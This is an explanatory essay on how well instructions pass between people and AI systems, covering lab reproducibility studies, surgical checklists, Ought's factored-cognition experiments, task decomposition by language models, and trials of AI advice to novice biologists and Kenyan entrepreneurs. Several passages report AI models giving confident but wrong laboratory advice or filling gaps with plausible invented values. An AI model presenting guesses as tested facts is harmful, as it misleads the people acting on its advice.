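Scientists can separate these causes better if several laboratories start with the same instructions and materials. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five American research centres measured how eight cancer drugs affect one line of breast cells. Every centre received identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, plus a detailed protocol. The protocol included advice that few beginners would think of, such as leaving a newly filled plate of cells on a bench for 20 minutes, away from draughts, because the vibrating shelves of an incubator can make the cells settle unevenly. Even so, the centres' first estimates of the drugs' potency differed by a factor of up to 200.

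The researchers had expected genetic differences between batches of cells to matter a great deal, but results varied less between batches from different laboratories than between centres using the same batch. A more important cause of variation was how the centres counted cells. One centre estimated the number of living cells by measuring ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, while the others counted cells under a microscope. For the drug neratinib, the two methods gave almost the same maximum effect. For etoposide, they differed by 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, because a drug can change how much ATP a cell contains without killing it. A centre that tested the ATP method only on neratinib would have thought it a safe substitute. The protocol had listed the ATP method as an alternative, with a warning about this problem.

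At another centre, the image software counted dead cells as live ones. This mistake was especially hard to find because a person following the protocol would not normally see the software's counting rules.

Two years after the first measurements, a newly trained technician with no previous experience of such work repeated them at the lead centre, using new supplies and the same robots for dispensing drugs and washing plates. The results matched the earlier ones. When the other centres tried again, following the protocol as closely as they could, their differences also shrank. For 90% of the potency measurements, the standard error was within a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the technician. One centre still measured ATP. The researchers estimate that making such work reproducible adds about 20% to the cost of a large study. They did not test how much of the technician's success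 came from the document, the training or the robots.

In another case, the difference really did come from the cells. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* reports that breast cancer cells at Brown University and Johns Hopkins University grew very differently in response to the hormone estradiol, even though both laboratories used cells from the same supplier's lot, followed the same written procedures and gave staff formal training. Johns Hopkins then shipped its cells to Brown, where one person examined both sets and still found differences. Better instructions could not have fixed this. A standard identity test had not revealed the problem, so the laboratories had to move the cells to find it.

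According to the University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*, three laboratories that study ageing in worms had to spend more than a year on pilot experiments and discuss their methods "in excruciating detail" to remove nearly all the systematic differences in survival between them. Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips still found that individual trials were much less reproducible than the laboratories' overall results.

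Two groups can find a difference between their methods much sooner by working in the same room. The cell biologist Mina Bissell, in *the risk of the replication drive*, advises scientists who can't repeat a result by email and telephone to visit the original laboratory or invite someone from it. Bissell's laboratory in California and one in Boston could not get matching results when they sorted cells from breast tissue, although their methods seemed identical. Working side by side, they discovered that one group stirred the tissue vigorously while the other rocked it gently. The drug company Amgen confirmed only 11% of a set of cancer papers, and Bissell suggests that the figure might be much higher if more companies sent people to the original laboratories. But Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis, who reported Amgen's results in 2012, wrote that its scientists had occasionally repeated an experiment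 in the original investigator's laboratory, so visits may not help as much as Bissell hopes.

In *Multi-Center Study on Sample Preparation and Feature Selection Effects*, laboratories separately followed one protocol to prepare slices of human pancreas, intestine and spleen for a kind of chemical imaging. The samples differed more between organs than between laboratories. Telling a spleen from a pancreas takes less precision than measuring the potency of a drug, so laboratories can get the right answer even if more detail is lost in the handoff.

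Scientists can also avoid handing over a procedure by doing the work at one site. *A multi-omic analysis of MCF10A cells provides a resource for integrative assessment* describes a later project on the breast cells that the five centres had used. The researchers grew the cells at a single site whenever they could, and those at a second site grew their own only for a technique that required it.

### Surgical checklists

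A surgical checklist is a much shorter document, written for people who already know how to do the work. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through around an operation, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the surgery. Haynes and colleagues compared results at eight hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%, even though staff did not complete every item.

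Hospitals across Ontario then adopted checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could easily explain both changes. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit but not with anything like the near-halving in the first study. No single hospital showed a significant fall in deaths, but at these rates an average hospital had only about eight deaths in three months, too few to detect any realistic improvement.

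The same kind of document may have worked in one place and not the other because people used it differently. Patient Safety Solutions mentions a debate over whether the first hospitals improved because of the checklist or because of an accompanying change in culture. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape doubted that hospitals there had used the checklist as fully as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick the box for "team members have introduced themselves" even if they haven't. Complication rates before the checklist also differed greatly between the two studies, partly because they measured complications differently, and Ontario may have had less room to improve. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes could have affected the results of both.

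A firm with an artifact chain can be misled by the information that comes back. A planner who received only the completed checklists from Ontario would have believed that staff were carrying out the instructions almost perfectly.

### What closes each gap

Collins (2001) later studied physicists who measured how long a vibrating sapphire crystal keeps ringing. Russian scientists had made these measurements about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat them, and Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He also lists several reasons why a reader may not learn what the writer knows, and the remedy depends on the reason.

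Some knowledge is missing from a written procedure because the writer kept it secret or the journal had no room for it. A willing writer can fix this with a longer document. Most of the missing details in the cancer papers were probably of this kind, since helpful authors could supply cell counts and injection volumes when asked.

In other cases, the writer doesn't think a detail is worth mentioning, and the reader doesn't know to ask about it. In the laser study, a scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that a laser built elsewhere worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which people at the time thought unimportant. Someone with experience of several lasers had to look at the equipment to discover this, because no list of questions would have revealed it.

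People may also do something important out of habit without knowing that it matters. A visitor can pick up the habit without anyone noticing. If somebody does notice, one sentence such as "stir the tissue vigorously" or "leave the plate on the bench for 20 minutes" may be enough to pass it on. Much tacit knowledge can therefore be made explicit once someone investigates it, though that may take a year of pilot experiments.

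Other knowledge is easier to show than to describe. In the sapphire work, a physicist greased the thread that held the crystal by drawing it across the bridge of the nose. A film would probably teach this better than a written description. Some skills, such as balancing on a bicycle or speaking grammatically, come only with practice. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to a community rather than to any one person. If so, a new member can acquire it only by spending time with other members.

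A firm can sometimes remove the need for a skill. The technician in the drug study did not need a steady hand because a robot dispensed the tiny amounts of liquid. The lamp firm could give its assemblers screwdrivers that stop at a set force, so that nobody has to feel when a screw in soft plastic is tight enough. A planner can put that force in a document, but would have to get it from tests or an experienced assembler, and change it if a new batch of plastic were softer.

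### Questions and their cost

In construction, a builder who finds that the drawings put a pipe through a steel beam sends the architect or engineer a formal "request for information", and the answer becomes part of the project's records. This works because the builder can see the clash. The centre that measured ATP had no reason to ask, because its numbers looked normal. Questions can resolve only the problems that people notice while following the instructions, so somebody has to compare results from different places to find the rest.

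Waiting for answers can also delay a project. Suppose 40 questions arise while workers put up a building, and each takes a week to answer. The project loses almost no time if the workers can always do something else while they wait, but it loses eight weeks if one question in five stops all work. An architect on the site could answer many of those questions in minutes, but would have less time for other projects.

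Software teams face similar delays even though they can send documents instantly. James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found in 2003 that changes to a program took considerably longer when the people making them worked at different sites. These changes also involved more people than similar changes at a single site, which seemed to account for much of the delay. Managers might therefore speed up such work more by reducing the number of people whose answers it depends on than by writing longer specifications.

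### Instructions written for one reader

In nearly all these studies, the writers produced one document for many readers and could not know what equipment each reader had. Some had finished the work years before anyone asked about it and had little to gain by helping. An AI planner could tailor a procedure to one technician's machines and experience, and answer questions within seconds at any hour. This would remove some of the worst obstacles in the cancer project, where a third of requests brought no help. It would help less when lawyers delayed a plasmid or when cells had changed.

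An AI planner could also be in the position of the go-betweens in the laser study, who had all the details but had never built the device. If it learned laboratory methods mainly from published papers, which leave out the cell densities and injection volumes, it may fill these in with plausible values. The researchers on the cancer project could see that a number was missing and ask for it, but a technician whose protocol looks complete has less reason to ask. The owners of a lamp firm could reduce this risk by having the system mark which settings came from a test and which it estimated, so that the factory knows which settings to try on a few lamps first.

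The studies can't show how often an ordinary handoff works, because researchers mostly study procedures that are new, difficult or in dispute, and don't publish papers on routine successes such as a laboratory following the leaflet in a test kit. None of the studies compared people who had only a document with people who had the same document and an expert to ask, which would measure how much being able to ask questions helps. Trials in which novices do laboratory work with an AI system's help come closer to that comparison.

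## Experiments that split one problem among people or models who see only a part

Researchers have also tested splitting a problem so that each person gets a fragment and may never see the whole. This is a more extreme division of work than having a technician follow another laboratory's protocol, because the technician at least knows what the experiment is about. If people can split hard problems this way, a firm could build a difficult plan from many small contributions, each simple enough for someone to check.

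### A person with a hundred copies

Ought explains this approach, called factored cognition, with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as able and willing as the original and also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. A hundred copies add 25 hours of thinking. If each of them has 100 copies too, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

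In 2016 Paul Christiano named the unlimited version HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same machine. Each person must pass on only questions smaller than their own, because nothing gets done if everyone passes the question on unchanged. Someone asked to prove a theorem might see that it would follow from three simpler results and give one to each of three copies of themselves. A copy who can prove a result in the time available does so, and the others split theirs further. The branches don't communicate, so thousands of copies may prove the same thing.

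Christiano wanted AI systems to stand in for the copies. Developers would train a model to imitate a person answering small questions, then let a person use many copies of that model to answer a larger one. They would train the next model to imitate the person using those copies, and repeat the process. This form of process-based training might eventually go beyond what any person can do alone. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought argued that a bad result could only come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than rewarding a system for results.

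If splitting problems costs too much, developers will train their systems some other way and the plan will fail commercially. Even people who liked the idea expected it to be expensive. One participant in the discussion of HCH guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten questions, could start without calculus and reach general relativity. That would take over a billion days of work, which is tolerable only if models do nearly all of it.

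Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, built software that records how people split questions and reuses their answers. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two small expressions, the software could evaluate every other one without help. So people who see only fragments can, in principle, carry out any computation whose steps are already known. Stuhlmüller expected the most trouble from problems like those halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a student can solve only after weeks of easier exercises. A person with 15 minutes has no time for those.

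### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from the website Project Euler. Solving these puzzles takes both a mathematical idea and a working program. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for another player who was new to the problem. The website automatically confirmed correct final answers.

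The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. On one of the four, three players in a row built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. On another problem, 13 turns produced a number that was off by a hundred-millionth, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. The program had become too complicated for anyone to track down the bug in ten minutes.

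One player recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. This player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step. In one puzzle about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Ought found that writing tests for parts of the program also seemed to help, as did spending some of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player. New players tended to try to solve as much as they could themselves, and needed several turns to learn that the group did better when they left more of the work to others.

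The relay's result of four out of 40 partly reflects limited time and skill. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and Owain Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent 72 minutes per problem on average, but only 25 of the 40 problems had more than five players, so many chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans therefore concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, and they had made no rigorous comparison with solo work to confirm it. A team that had practised together for a month might do much better.

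### Trees of questions

Ought also built Mosaic, an app that arranges a problem as a tree of questions and shows each participant only one of them, whereas relay players could read everything their predecessors had left. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people from AI research organisations worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds at a time. The groups finished only a few questions, because one that takes a single person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours.

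Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a participant could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Assigning questions to participants was also harder than expected for a human manager, so the programmers automated it. Participants hadn't settled on conventions such as whether to return time they couldn't use. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time. It judged factored cognition neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

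A later experiment tested whether people can *check* an argument in pieces, which matters to a firm whose approvers each see one document. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

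The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than guessing. With two levels of evidence and the cut-offs that worked best, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But the researchers chose those cut-offs after seeing the results, and other reasonable cut-offs lowered the figure to 59% or 55%, barely above chance. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined their estimates.

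The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the missing link between the excitement and the politics, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation can show that something is missing.

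Seven approvers at the lamp firm could make the same mistake. The test plan might correctly state that the bracket survives vibration, and the launch plan might promise that it fits any handlebar. Each plan reads well alone, and nobody notices that no document supports the claim about fit.

### Crowds that redraw their own plan

Researchers who study crowd work, in which people hired online do small paid tasks, had a practical interest in the same question. Early systems gave workers tiny tasks in a fixed order, which worked for jobs like copy-editing or labelling pictures of galaxies. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues instead hired experts for engineering and design work, linked their tasks in a sequence, and used software to manage the handoffs.

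When the same group tried more open-ended goals, the fixed sequences kept failing in pilot projects because nobody could list all the tasks beforehand. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues instead gave workers roles in a hierarchy, as in a film crew, and let anyone propose a change to the tasks, the roles or the hierarchy itself. Someone one level up accepted or rejected each proposal. When the organisation needed a new skill, the software found and hired a suitable person in a median of 14 minutes.

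Three outside leaders each got a budget and six weeks. One wanted an app for ambulance crews to report injuries on the way to hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning client workshops at the consulting firm Accenture. All three judged that they had met their goals, and expert reviewers rated every product acceptable. The 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. They also made 566 changes to their own organisations, nearly one for every task. Team leads, who were close to the work but could see more than one person's part of it, proposed about two-thirds of these changes.

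Many changes came from things that nobody could have included in the first plan. When local users tried the ambulance app, the team found that it didn't suit the most severe injuries and added 15 tasks to redesign it. The makers of the card game hired twelve poets to write a short poem for each card. They got the poems quickly, then realised that the set had no common tone and hired another poet to go through them all. Each poet had done the assigned task, but the leaders had wanted a unified deck, which depended on how the poems fit together.

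The researchers wanted to show that such an organisation could work at all, and had no comparison group. An ordinary team with the same $89,000 might have done as well. The goals were also partly adjustable. The Accenture team ran short of time and money after a redesign, and cut back what it had promised. Some workers wanted more careful planning and fewer changes. People largely stopped updating the official task list for small repairs and sorted them out by talking to each other.

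Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) titled their paper *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. The pilots support that claim for projects like these, where users' reactions determine what to build next, but it would be too strong for the galaxy pictures. The projects suggest that the list of documents in an artifact chain will have to change about as often as the documents do, so somebody needs the authority to change it.

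### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth thought HCH was hopeless as soon as he heard about it in 2019. In 2022 he published a criticism of the whole approach in a series he called "uncharitable rants", and added that his considered opinions were usually kinder. A Relay player had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the entire puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people could have predicted this. Even when everyone means well, dividing intellectual work is hard because good coordinators and good boundaries between tasks are scarce.

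He applied this to an experiment proposed by Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher. A person with a problem but no expertise would work with a model that has the expertise, and the experimenters would test whether the pair did as well as a human expert with the same problem. Wentworth replied that businesses run this experiment constantly. At a start-up, for example, a product designer who can't program works with an engineer who doesn't know what the designer wants. In his experience, a designer who also programs fluently does far better than the pair. He expected the same of a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. Firms would pay well for a general solution, but he knew of none.

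Comparing the pair with one person who has both sets of skills shows that handoffs lose something, but such people are rare. Most firms that need software hire separate designers and engineers and get usable products. Whether a lamp firm should split its planning depends on its alternatives, and it probably can't hire one person who knows optics, injection moulding, product law and retail.

One commenter, an engineer who had worked on many teams building complicated devices, explained where the loss comes from. Ten people could design something better than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change the software, and sometimes the answer to a chip problem was that the customer didn't need what the team had assumed. A hundred people with a tenth of the time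 each would never have found these solutions, because each would have looked for a fix inside their own part.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, questioned whether evidence from companies applies to HCH. In economic theory, most waste in organisations arises because people want different things. Copies of one person want the same thing, so the waste might mostly disappear. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had many coordination problems. He thought the harder part was information, particularly working out which contribution had caused a good or bad result.

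Another commenter supported this with a story about a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could safely do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything as long as they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and most of the negotiating stopped. The price helped even though the housemates already had the same aim, because it let each of them see how much risk their plans posed to the others. Wei Dai accepted that, but replied that conflicting interests add a further loss, and that HCH can use unlimited free labour to gather information.

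Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while a system made of copies of one model has to work them out only once and can therefore use much more elaborate ones. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depended on elaborate procedures, researchers should already be testing them on people. Before anyone played Relay, Shah had also predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder puzzles, though he would have been considerably more hopeful about half an hour.

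Wentworth also worried that in a very large tree, the messages that reach the top would be the ones people were most inclined to pass on, which needn't be the true ones. Someone near the bottom might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is gripping enough, the next person passes it on, and the same selection repeats over many levels. This can happen even if everyone in the tree is honest. A commenter asked whether it would still happen if the tree were advising laboratory scientists, who could test many of the smaller answers by experiment. Wentworth said that access to experiments would make him a lot more optimistic. An artifact chain has this advantage over pure HCH because people act on the documents and can report what happened.

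### A million moves without a mistake

Once language models could do some of the small tasks, developers could borrow methods from crowdsourcing research. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers for methods that carry over, such as giving several workers the same task to get a wider range of answers. Wentworth noted in 2022 that the successful demonstrations he knew of had used tasks that were easy to split, and that the researchers had chosen the split themselves.

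In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, to decide whether a problem was small enough to solve directly or should be split. After splitting a problem, the model solved the pieces and merged the answers. It could also make one piece depend on another's answer, for example by writing "reverse the list from P-1", where P-1 is an earlier piece. Each piece had to contain everything needed to solve it, because the model didn't see the larger problem while working on a piece.

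The test problems were simple. In one, the model had to take a certain letter from every word in a list and join the letters. Splitting the task began to beat direct attempts at some length above 20 words when the model had examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words when it had examples of other tasks. In a second problem, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, and splitting did better from about six words. A stronger model would probably benefit from splitting only on longer lists than these, since it can handle longer lists directly.

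Splitting overtakes the direct approach on longer lists because the model handles each word less accurately as the list grows. If it handles each word correctly 99.5% of the time in a list of 10 but only 97% of the time in a list of 50, it would get a whole list of 50 right 22% of the time when working directly. If it splits that list into five tens, and the split and the merge each succeed 95% of the time, it would get the list right 70% of the time. With only 10 words, it would succeed 95% of the time directly, and the two extra steps would cause more failures than they could prevent. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the model to correct any mistakes it noticed while merging, but errors in the pieces still often ended up in the final answer.

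*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as finely as possible. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out all the moves usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

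MAKER made a separate request to a model for every move, giving it only the information needed for that move. It repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discarded badly formatted answers, since a model that gets the format wrong often gets the move wrong too. The system completed the puzzle without error, using relatively small models.

The mathematics of the voting shows why this works. Suppose a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. The vote then picks the correct answer with probability

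pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right has practically no chance of completing a million-move puzzle. If the winning answer for each move must lead by three votes, the model completes the puzzle 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99% and takes only about four requests per move.

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, though, even when that answer is wrong. If the model gets one kind of move right only 40% of the time, and its wrong answers agree, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes lowers accuracy on that move to 16%. Meyerson and colleagues therefore need every step to be small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They also defined the steps in advance, and a short ordinary program can solve the whole puzzle. They chose the puzzle to measure reliability, and it works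 well for that purpose.

In MAKER, nobody had to work out the next step, and checking a step took a few more requests. The Relay players had to invent their steps as they went along and could confirm only the final answer. A test for each part of the program might have caught the bug that was still there after 41 players. Parts of the lamp firm's work resemble MAKER's puzzle. For example, a model could go through 400 customer complaints one at a time and mark whether each mentions the bracket, with a vote on every complaint. Voting on a launch plan is much harder, because no two drafts would match and the most common idea in them may simply be the most ordinary one.

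### Splitting an intervention

All these experiments except the flash organisations split questions, and a wrong answer doesn't change the question. MAKER could generate a move four times because no disk moved until the vote was over. The firm can likewise ask for four price lists, but it can't announce four different prices to the same shop and keep whichever got the best reaction.

Actions also change the conditions for other actions. Suppose one team finds that selling the lamp online for $25 would bring in 2,000 extra sales, and another finds that selling it through specialist bicycle shops would bring in 1,500. Each may be right about its own proposal, but if the shops refuse to stock a lamp that customers can get more cheaply online, a firm that does both will gain 2,000 sales rather than 3,500. The method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues can feed one answer into another question,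 but only after the model has identified that the second depends on the first. When the task is a list of words, the instructions make this dependence plain, but the lamp firm may find out only when a shop's buyer sees the website and cancels the order.

Even gathering information can change the situation. If the firm asks five factories for quotes to learn what the lamp would cost to make, all five learn that a new lamp is coming. A trial price in the web store gives customers an idea of what the lamp ought to cost, which affects every later trial.

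The firm can still split much of the thinking behind its actions. Twenty reviewers can each look for a different hazard in the same drawing without interfering with each other, because looking at a drawing doesn't change it. But one reader needs to see both the online price and the contracts with the shops before either goes out.

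## Trials in which people act on instructions or advice from AI

Most of the earlier experiments ended with an answer on a screen. In several recent trials, people in laboratories, shops and clinics acted on what an AI system told them, and researchers measured the results. Most of these trials randomly assigned people to work with or without the AI, which allows a fair comparison that was never possible with the evidence from armies and factories.

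These trials don't compare an artifact chain with its alternative, an AI system that acts directly. None of them let the model run the laboratory or the shop. Researchers could test the model alone only when the task was to name something, such as an illness.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. To test whether AI could give beginners skills that somebody might misuse to make a dangerous virus, its researchers chose low-risk tasks that need similar skills.

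*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group could ask a person for help.

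The researchers gave participants a goal for each task, such as keeping human cells alive over several generations, but no method. They had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Participants could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, ranging from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

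Active Site's figures for the separate tasks, including a warm-up and an extra task at the end, look a little better for AI.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The evidence is strongest for growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. A gap this large would seldom occur by chance, but it is weaker evidence because it was one of several comparisons. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis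 later because so few people had finished.

They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people went through the steps in sequence, so a few capable participants could put their group ahead at many steps.

The results also bear on how errors build up over a chain of tasks. Participants had to succeed with the cells before starting on the virus, so anyone who succeeded with both the DNA and the virus had completed all three core tasks. If success at one of these two were independent of success at the other, about 3% of the AI group (18% × 16%) and 2% of the internet group (12% × 18%) would have completed both. In fact, 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group did. The difference amounts to a handful of people and could be due to chance, but it is consistent with some people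 tending to succeed across tasks and others tending to fail.

Before the trial, a group of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The researchers had planned for even higher rates. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore evidence against the large benefit many experts expected, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

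The experts made the opposite mistake about the cell task. They expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the beginners managed it with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video of someone handling cells can convey some of the tacit knowledge that written methods leave out.

### A bad plan or unskilled hands

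Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on know-how that no text can supply. Others thought the models of 2025 had given poor advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested these explanations by examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing anything by hand. A capable model could solve that part on a screen. According to the original records, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the main difficulty seemed to be the hands-on work.

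But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 31 followed a plan that could not work. The success rate at the bench was 41% (12 out of 29) among people with a workable plan, compared with 21% (12 out of 56) among the original group.

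If all 60 had found a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a good plan may also have been more careful at the bench. And 17 of the 29 with a workable plan failed, so better advice would have removed only part of the difficulty.

In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. A beginner is unlikely to spot a wrong choice in a confidently written plan that looks complete. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded requests better. They therefore expect a new trial to show a larger benefit, though someone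 would have to repeat the bench work to confirm it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a large benefit from AI on computer-based work. Beginners answered biology questions and did related coding, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A firm that tested an AI planner only with written questions would get much more favorable results than it would from laboratory work.

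### Letting the system see the bench

Showing the AI the work through a camera might help, since a beginner may not mention that a liquid has turned cloudy. In the Active Site trial, people could upload photographs to the models, and 60% did so at least once. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed with the cells.

In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text. They also kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

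For the pilot, the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, a text model. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a certain protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so participants didn't rely on the AI or the internet alone. Some users complained that the model's long answers slowed them down.

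These attempts used early tools, and a system that reliably recognised the equipment might do much better. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which displays guidance over what the worker sees, because it could show a movement instead of describing it. But there would be no finished protocol to inspect beforehand, as with the spoken instructions that Davidson and Hadshar imagine for factories.

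### Advice to small businesses

The trial closest to the lamp firm's situation involved entrepreneurs in Kenya. Researchers randomly gave some of them an AI business assistant based on GPT-4, then measured revenues and profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*) reports no detectable average effect.

Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. These figures are less certain than the average effect across all entrepreneurs because they come from splitting the sample, but the gap between the two groups was more than 0.2 standard deviations.

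The gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs seems to have come from which advice they chose to carry out. The researchers found no sign that stronger entrepreneurs asked better questions or received different advice.

Suppose the lamp firm's adviser suggests a 20% discount, a repair service and a stall at a cycling fair. Each lamp sells for $29 and earns $5, so the discount, at $5.80, would turn every sale into a loss. An owner who knows the margin will see this, but one who has never worked it out may pick the discount because it is the easiest to start. Both owners have the same list and complete control over what the firm does.

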